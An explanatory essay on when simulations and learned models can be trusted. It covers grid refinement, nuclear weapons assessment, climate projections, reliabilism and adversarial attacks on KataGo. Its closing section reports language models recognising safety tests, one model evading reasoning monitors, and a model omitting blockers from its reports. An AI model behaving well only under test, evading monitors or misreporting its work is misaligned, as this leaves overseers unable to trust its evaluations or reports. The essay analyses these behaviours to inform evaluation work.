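| ½ second | 465.5 m | 24.5 m |
| ¼ second | 477.75 m | 12.25 m |

Halving the step halves the error, so the program is solving its equation correctly. But a real skydiver falls only about 300 metres in the first ten seconds, because air resistance matters at that speed. The equation leaves out air resistance, so more accurate arithmetic can't fix the discrepancy. The same equation would work well for a steel ball rolling off a table.

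### Testing code when nobody knows the answer

Few useful simulations have a formula to check the results against. Programmers can test the code on simpler problems that do, but these often don't use the most complicated parts of the code, where mistakes are most likely. To test those parts, they can use a *manufactured solution*, which means they pick an answer first, then alter the problem so that this answer is correct.

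For example, a better equation for the skydiver includes air resistance, so that the speed v grows at a rate of 9.8 − 0.003v². The programmer picks a made-up answer, v = t², where t is the time in seconds. This speed grows at a rate of 2t, but the equation would give 9.8 − 0.003t⁴. The programmer adds the difference, 2t − 9.8 + 0.003t⁴, to the equation as an extra term. Now v = t² is an exact solution, and a correct program should produce speeds close to 1, 4 and 9 after one, two and three seconds, and closer still with shorter time steps. If someone had typed v instead of v², the speeds would approach other values as the steps got shorter.

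The test checks only the arithmetic, so it doesn't matter that nobody falls like this. But the programmer's choice of answer affects which mistakes the test can catch. The speed t² is never negative, so this test would miss a mistake in how the program handles upward motion.

For the real problem, engineers usually repeat the simulation on finer grids. A program that simulates air divides space into small cells, and halving their width should bring the result closer to the exact solution. Suppose an engineer calculates the drag on a wing, in some convenient unit, on three grids, each twice as fine as the last:

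| Grid | Result | Change from previous grid |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1.160 | – |
| Medium | 1.040 | −0.120 |
| Fine | 1.010 | −0.030 |

The second change is a quarter of the first. If the error is proportional to the cell width raised to some power p, halving the width divides both the error and these changes by 2ᵖ. Here 2ᵖ = 4, so p = 2, which engineers call *second-order convergence*. The engineer can also estimate the exact solution. If the fine grid's error is e, the medium grid's error is 4e, and the difference between them is 3e = 0.030. So e = 0.010, and the estimate is 1.010 − 0.010 = 1.000.

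If theory predicts that the method converges at second order, observing that rate is good evidence that the program implements the method correctly, since many coding mistakes slow convergence. The engineer can check the estimate on a fourth grid, which should give 1.0025. The results may start to change again if finer cells capture small eddies that the coarser ones could not represent.

None of this shows that a real wing would have a drag of 1.000. The skydiver program converges on 490 metres, and the wing program would converge just as well if its equations left out the ice on the wing. Checking the predicted drag requires measuring a real wing.

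Refining the grid also takes much more computation. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation produces eight times as many cells, and the program usually has to take time steps half as long, so the work grows about 16-fold. Halving the width twice multiplies the work by about 256. Researchers therefore often lack the computing power to refine the grids of the largest simulations, which are also the ones people are least able to follow.

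### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last in September 1992 (Losey, *Experts*, 2025). Since then it has relied on simulations and partial experiments to judge whether its weapons would work. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories give their opinion on whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether explosive tests need to resume. The official position is still that such tests are not needed, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

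The partial experiments reproduce stages of an explosion. In one type, researchers shock a substitute for plutonium so hard that it flows like a liquid. In another, they compress real plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also use lasers and other machines to recreate extreme temperatures and pressures. The laboratories compare their simulations with the results of these experiments and with records of the old tests.

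Since 2001 they have summarised much of this evidence by comparing a safety margin, M, with the total uncertainty, U. The National Academies' *Overview*, a chapter from a 2009 review of the method, gives the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5, and a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the uncertainty is 15, so M/U is about 3.3. Even in the worst case, the detonator needs 105 volts and gets 140. A ratio near 1 would mean the worst case is close to failure.

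Engineers can measure a detonator's voltage as often as they like, but they can't do the same for processes that involve a nuclear explosion, such as the first stage releasing enough energy to set off the second. For these processes, both the margin and the uncertainty come partly from simulations, so an error in the code could make the ratio of margin to uncertainty look higher than it is.

The source of the uncertainty also matters. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, another chapter of the review, describes two hypothetical stockpiles that both seem 90% reliable. In the first, manufacturing varies enough that one device in ten fails, so using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99%. In the second, the devices are nearly identical, but scientists are unsure about a property of the material. There is a 90% chance that all the devices work and a 10%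 chance that they all fail, so using a second device doesn't help. A simulation error is the second kind of risk if every weapon depends on the same mistaken result.

The review called the method sound and valuable but found serious gaps in the evidence behind it. With the best physics models, computers were too slow to refine the grids until the results stopped changing, and in practice the laboratories did not estimate the errors this caused. Scientists also set adjustable numbers in the code to fit chosen test data. Errors from a coarse grid and from mistaken physics could therefore cancel out in a simulation of an old test but not in one of a different weapon. The review described comparison with experiment as "the only connection between a simulation and reality", but said that nobody had a clear way to tell whether a new problem was close enough to past experiments, so experts had to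 judge.

Computers have become much faster since 2009, and El Capitan now runs full three-dimensional weapon simulations. That helps with the grids, but there are still no new full-scale tests, and refurbished warheads gradually move away from the tested designs. One proposed solution was a new warhead, based on tested ones, that would be larger and heavier in exchange for wider margins. Congress refused to fund it for 2008. Wider margins are still a good idea for anything people can't fully check, because they make a given error less likely to matter.

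Nobody has set off one of these weapons since 1992, so no full explosion has tested the assessments since then. Confidence in them depends heavily on more than a thousand earlier explosions, so they are a good precedent for trusting simulations of well-tested designs but a poor one for new designs. The policy of not testing may also change. In October 2025 President Trump called for new tests, citing other countries' programmes, though the energy secretary said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) still described a return to explosive testing as a threat.

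### Climate projections and what happened next

Climate projections can be checked against the temperatures that follow, though this takes decades. In 2020, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, which compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with later warming. They did not rely on how well models reproduce past temperatures, because modellers can adjust uncertain numbers to match the past, whereas nobody in 1970 could adjust a model to match temperatures in 2000. Projections of warming made in the 1970s also did not simply continue a known trend, since scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades.

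Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming. But a projection can fail because its assumptions about future emissions were wrong, even if its physics was right. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model projected for a given *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They divided the warming by the forcing from human activity and multiplied the result by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

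Suppose the real forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre and the world warms by 0.5 °C, which corresponds to 1.85 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. A model whose authors overestimated emissions, and so expected forcing to rise by 1.5 watts, might project 0.75 °C. That overestimates the warming by half, but the model is still right about how the climate responds to forcing, because its projection also corresponds to 1.85 °C for a doubling.

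| Measure | Consistent with observations | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 of 17 | 0.69 |
| Warming for a given forcing | 14 of 17 | 0.69 |

(A skill score of 1 is perfect agreement, and a score below 0 is worse than predicting no change.)

The best-known projection, James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, overestimated the warming by about 54%. Part of the overestimate arose because the forcing in that scenario grew about 27% too fast. Relative to that forcing, the model warmed roughly a fifth too much, which is within the uncertainty.

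The correction brought five projections into line with the observations but put one, a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell, out of line. Several models from the 1970s warmed too readily because they ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low, and the two errors largely cancelled. Anyone who checked these models only against the temperature record would have overrated them.

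RealClimate (2019) concluded that the study should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". This conclusion is fair for the link between forcing and global warming, which even the simplest models captured. However, the 17 projections are weaker evidence than 17 independent results would be, because they came from 14 publications and several shared a model. The average skill score also stayed the same after the correction. A good record on global average temperature is weak evidence for a modern model's projection of rainfall in one river valley, because that projection depends on details the old models lacked.

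### Can anyone prove a model of nature right?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. Natural systems are open, so influences from outside the model can always affect them, and people never have complete data. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions match observations is also a logical mistake, since a false model can make the same predictions.

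Two versions of a groundwater model can fit the same measurements and make different predictions. Suppose a model matches the water level in every well in a valley and predicts that pollution from a factory will reach the river in 20 years. If the flow is steady, doubling both the amount of rain that soaks into the ground and the ease with which water moves through the rock leaves the water levels unchanged, because twice as much water passes through rock that lets it through twice as easily. But the water moves twice as fast, so the pollution arrives in 10 years. More measurements of water levels can't settle which version is right, but a tracer dye could, by showing how fast the water moves.

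Oreskes and colleagues allow that agreement with observations can partly confirm a model, but they see models mainly as aids to thinking about a problem. Others in the same field regarded validation as essential, and Rykiel (1996) complained that the literature was full of such contradictions. The disagreement is partly about words. Engineers who verify a program claim only that it solves its equations, and grid refinement can support that claim even if the equations are false. But Oreskes and colleagues are right to criticize anyone who tells the public that a "validated" model is true.

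In 2009 the philosopher Wendy Parker proposed a more useful standard. Scientists already know that a climate model isn't true in every detail, so she argued that they should test whether it is *adequate for a purpose*. The groundwater model is adequate for deciding how deep to dig a well but may be useless for deciding when to warn people downstream. In later work she added that adequacy depends on who uses the model and how. Even a very accurate model can't help a forecaster who needs an answer by evening if it takes a month to run.

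On this view, a successful test counts only if an inadequate model would probably have failed it. The well measurements are a poor test for the warning, since the wrong model passes too. Distant predictions remain a problem under this standard. Nobody can yet check whether a model is adequate for projecting rainfall in 2100, so scientists have to argue from its physics and its performance on related questions.

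### How far does the precedent extend to learned models?

Much of the evidence supporting a simulation is independent of its own track record. Physicists have tested the laws of motion and the conservation of energy in many experiments, so a simulation based on them starts with some credibility in situations nobody has observed. A model that learns from data usually has no such support. The weather model whose training data lacked the strongest cyclones, for example, predicted storms that were too weak. The difference is one of degree, because simulations share this weakness where they include rules fitted to data, as climate models do for processes smaller than their grid cells.

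People can also read a simulation's code and switch off parts of it to see what each one does. If they remove air resistance from the skydiver program, the distance grows to 490 metres. The code that runs a neural network is readable too, but the network's behaviour depends on learned numbers that no programmer chose. The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2022 that this makes trained networks opaque in a second way. People can't follow how either a simulation or a network gets from input to output, but with a network they often don't know what it has learned from the data either. The programmer of a simulation knows what its variables stand for.

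Learned models generally have no counterpart to grid refinement, because there is usually no equation whose exact solution their answers should approach. AlphaFold's users can check that a computer ran the network correctly, but that does not show that a protein has the predicted shape. Networks trained to solve a known equation quickly are an exception, because a user can put the network's answer back into the equation and check how closely it fits without understanding how the network produced it.

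A simulation also behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Its developers may still tune it to match known results, as when they adjust a climate model to fit the past, so the best protection is to test it on results they haven't seen. This also works for protein and weather models, which cannot distinguish a test from ordinary use. It works less well for language models, which may recognise a test or may have learned to convince reviewers. The history of simulation therefore gives some support for trusting AlphaFold on familiar proteins, but very little for trusting a language model's advice because reviewers have rated the model highly.

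The weapons laboratories now use machine learning alongside simulations to design and assess weapons, according to GAO. Anyone who relies on the combined results needs to know which parts come from tested equations and which come from patterns in data.

Engineers can still use margins with a learned model. Suppose a network predicts that a steel part can carry 30 tonnes, the network's largest error on 500 similar parts was 4 tonnes, and the part has to carry 10. The margin is 20 tonnes, five times the largest known error, so an engineer could reasonably accept the part without knowing how the network reached its answer. That would be much riskier if another program had designed the part by searching through millions of shapes for the one with the highest predicted strength. The search would favour shapes whose strength the network overestimates, so the network's errors on the 500 parts would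 no longer be a reliable guide to its error on this one.

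## Is a reliable record enough without understanding?

An engineer who trusts a network because it was nearly right about 500 steel parts is relying on its record. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify believing an answer that nobody understands. A record is also often weaker statistical evidence than people expect.

### The case for trusting a record

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. Under this theory, called *reliabilism*, people can trust their eyesight even if they don't know how it works, but they can't trust wishful thinking. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) suggests that it must be well above half. Goldman also argued that reasoning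 justifies a conclusion only if it starts from justified beliefs. A program that reads X-rays reliably therefore doesn't justify a diagnosis if a careless clerk gave it the wrong patient's X-ray.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations and call the result *computational reliabilism*. Researchers may believe a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even though nobody can follow its calculations. To show that it does, they can verify and validate the simulation, check how well its techniques have worked before, ask experts whether its assumptions are sensible, and carry out a *robustness analysis*, which compares models built in different ways to see whether they agree.

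For example, one group simulated an influenza epidemic in Italy with two models. One represented individual people, and the other divided the country into areas linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would be infected, because it assumed that people mix evenly. Their agreement is a limited reason to believe the predicted timing, because the models also shared their starting conditions and could have shared a mistake. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement a weak source and verification and validation stronger ones, but they have no way to measure how much each contributes.

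Medicine has long relied on treatments' track records. The philosopher Alex London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. He argued that accuracy should usually matter more than explanation when hospitals choose AI systems, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. A well-known case from the 1980s supports him. Doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats because these were known to precede sudden deaths, but they had no record showing that the drugs saved lives. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a trial first reported in 1989 found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo.

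### Norman the clairvoyant

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence that he has this power, or that such powers exist. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. According to simple reliabilism, his belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. But the belief seems no better than a hunch to BonJour and many other philosophers.

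Goldman later replied that people judge beliefs using mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles processes on most people's unreliable list, so they call Norman's belief unjustified. This may explain people's reaction to the story, but it doesn't settle whether they are right.

Suppose Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, writes down 300 of his clairvoyant beliefs, checks them against the newspapers, and finds that all of them were true. He still has no idea how his power works, but he now has a good reason to trust his clairvoyant beliefs about the President. BonJour's example therefore counts against relying on a process that nobody has checked, but not against relying on a known record, which is what people have for AlphaFold or a weather model.

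Durán and Formanek build this into their theory. Researchers don't have to follow the simulation's steps, but they do have to give reasons for thinking their ways of testing it are reliable. Those reasons may need support too, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) also favours a combination, in this case of reliabilism and its main rival, *evidentialism*, which holds that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. Beddor finds problems with most existing attempts to join the two theories, but is cautiously optimistic that a better one can keep the advantages of both.

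### Which record applies?

A harder problem for reliabilism is how to describe the process that produces a belief. Beddor gives the example of seeing a dog through a window. The process could be described as vision, vision of a dog, or vision of a living creature in good light on a Tuesday afternoon, and each may have a different success rate. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. It also applies to a machine's record, because the success rate may depend on how the machine's process is described.

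Suppose a hospital has compared a program's readings of 10,000 chest X-rays with later diagnoses. The next patient has a pacemaker, and the hospital will use its new scanner:

| Earlier patients | Readings | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 97% |
| With a pacemaker | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| On the new scanner | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| With a pacemaker, on the new scanner | 2 | 1 | 50% |

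The last row describes the patient best, but two readings are almost no evidence about the next one. Narrowing the description further would leave only this patient, with no record. The first row has plenty of data but hides the trouble with pacemakers, and 200 readings are enough to show that this trouble is more than chance. A radiologist who knows that a pacemaker hides part of the lung would use the second row.

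The radiologist can choose the row without understanding the program, but has to know something about X-rays and lungs. If nobody had thought to record which patients had pacemakers, the hospital would have quoted 97%. Relying on a record, like judging whether a model is adequate for a purpose, therefore takes some understanding of what makes a new case similar to the old ones.

Software makes this worse because it changes. Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, so old evidence about it still applies. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, on 3 September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A hospital that had spent those ten weeks testing the older model would then have to decide how much of that record applied to the newer one.

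### Should high-stakes models be readable?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that a reliable record is not enough when a mistake could harm someone's health or take away their freedom. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for *interpretable* models, whose reasoning people can read. She opposes the common practice of using an unreadable model and adding a simpler explanation afterwards. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, so an explanation simple enough to read must sometimes be wrong about what the model does.

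One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It draws on more than 100 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a three-rule model that was about as accurate. This model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or have more than three previous offences. Someone can object to these rules, or notice that a clerk has typed four offences instead of two. A defendant who receives only a score from COMPAS has much less basis for challenging it.

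*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin wrote with David Carlson, describes another case. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the US government's air quality index with an outside company's secret model. The model sometimes rated heavily polluted air as safe to breathe. People who could see smoke had reason to doubt the rating, but they could not find out what had gone wrong.

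Reading a model can also reveal mistakes that don't show up in its record. In the 1990s, researchers compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One readable model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals had put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, where they did well. More tests on the same hospitals' patients would have confirmed the rule, but sending patients with asthma home because of it could have killed them. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers didn't recommend using it on patients because they couldn't tell what similar rules it had learned.

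London's supporters can reply that this was the wrong record. It showed what happened to patients under the old treatment, and the hospitals needed to know what would happen under the new one. A randomised trial would have measured that. But someone who had read the rule could have prevented the harm before the trial began, so the case still favours Rudin.

Rudin and Carlson go further and doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require an unreadable model. That seems right for decisions based on a short list of facts about a person, where simple models often do as well as complicated ones. It is less convincing for medical images or protein structures, where the best predictions come from large networks. Suppose an unreadable model misses two cancers in 100 and the best readable one misses four. Among 1,000 people with cancer, the readable model would miss 20 more. It makes sense to try a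 readable model first and to give it up only for a clear gain in accuracy, measured on the kind of patients the model will be used for.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a system has worked 3,000 times without a failure. Its true failure rate might still be above zero, because a system that fails rarely can easily get through 3,000 trials. If it fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set this chance to 5%:

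(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A system that failed once in 1,000 uses would have only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a system does complete them without a failure, people can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%, but they can't say that it is much lower. If a million people then used the system once each, the record would be consistent with almost 1,000 failures.

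Stronger claims require many more trials. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 3,000 trials supports only the claim that the rate is below 0.16%.

A reliable record is enough for many purposes. A spam filter can fail once in 1,000 messages without doing much harm, and many useful medical tests are wrong far more often. Aircraft must be much more reliable because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and a fault that caused a crash once in a million flights would cause dozens of crashes each year. The requirement for critical systems is therefore closer to one failure in a billion flights.

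NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed in 1993 that nobody can establish by testing alone that software has only a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

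Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could get around this by fixing each bug they find and projecting how the failure rate falls. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one correction and on 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to meet the aircraft standard, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing because rarer bugs take longer to appear.

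Another idea is to have separate teams write two programs, so that the system fails only if both do. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in ten billion hours, which meets the standard. But if one failure in 100 affects both programs, they fail together once in ten million hours, 1,000 times too often. Engineers can't just assume the failures are independent, and testing that assumption would take as long as testing the whole system.

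Software that rarely has to act and that engineers can test quickly is an exception. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Flight-control software handles at least ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify is "relatively modest".

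Aviation authorities require software developers to link each requirement to the code and to tests, and to have the work reviewed, rather than to prove a failure rate by testing. This process depends on people who understand the software, so aircraft are a poor precedent for trusting a neural network on its record alone.

### How a superhuman Go program lost

The 3/n rule also assumes that future cases resemble the trials. An opponent who can choose the cases breaks that assumption. This happened to KataGo, the program researchers used to grade professional Go players. By 2022 it was far stronger than any human, and Go enthusiasts and professionals had played it for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

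Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked when KataGo searched ahead very little or not at all, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the corrected program. This attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger to the ring only one move before losing it.

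This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions for each move, which can take more than an hour, it still lost 36 games out of 50. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied its games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the strategy against several superhuman programs.

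KataGo's developer began training it on positions with such rings in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of its games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and tried two defences of their own. One of these was an arms race, in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. These are some of the results, with the number of positions KataGo examined per move:

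| Version of KataGo | Positions per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |

The other defence was to build a Go program on a different type of neural network, but ring attacks beat that too. Another attack, which used no ring, got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched only 512 positions.

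The defences helped somewhat. A fresh attacker won 81% of games against the program from the arms race at 512 positions, but only 4% at 4,096, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a collection of the games. Still, 42% is a terrible result for a superhuman program against an opponent that most amateurs could beat.

Each defence worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on but failed against variations that Tseng and colleagues say people find no harder to handle. A person who understands why a ring can be captured can recognise the danger in a ring of any size, whereas KataGo had to learn each variation separately. Its accurate record against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness. A record that includes failed attempts by determined attackers is much better evidence, but the nine rounds show that the next attack can still succeed.

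### When the producer recognises a test

Unlike Go programs, some language models can detect when they are being tested, so they might behave well only in tests.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests without a failure, but recognises 90% of them as tests. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it treats a task as real. By the 3/n rule, those 300 passes support a failure rate below 1%, not the 0.1% that the full record seems to support. If the model recognises every test, the record gives no evidence of that behaviour. Testers usually don't know what share of the tests a model recognised, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

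A model that does something harmful in a test has shown that it will do so in at least some circumstances, even if it recognised the test. Tests that a model can recognise are therefore better at revealing faults than at ruling them out.

Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told the researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model linked to recognising tests, it misbehaved more often in some cases, which is direct evidence that recognising a test can affect the result.

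The problem has since grown. Transformer, a news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than an earlier OpenAI model to mention that it was being tested, even though it wrote out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent group that tested it, therefore concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI similarly warned in its own report that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

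*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that in November 2026 OpenAI found more signs of GPT-6.2 Astra recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. The drop in improper actions could mean that the model behaves better, or that it more often noticed that the office was simulated, and we can't tell which from the score. In two tests, the new model also more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. That finding is easier to interpret, because the model had no obvious reason to behave worse in a test than in real use.

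None of this shows that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves badly when it thinks nobody is testing it. A person who drives carefully during a driving test may drive just as carefully afterwards. But an insurer would learn more from a year of ordinary driving, and companies can learn more from a model's real work if they check enough of it to notice the failures.
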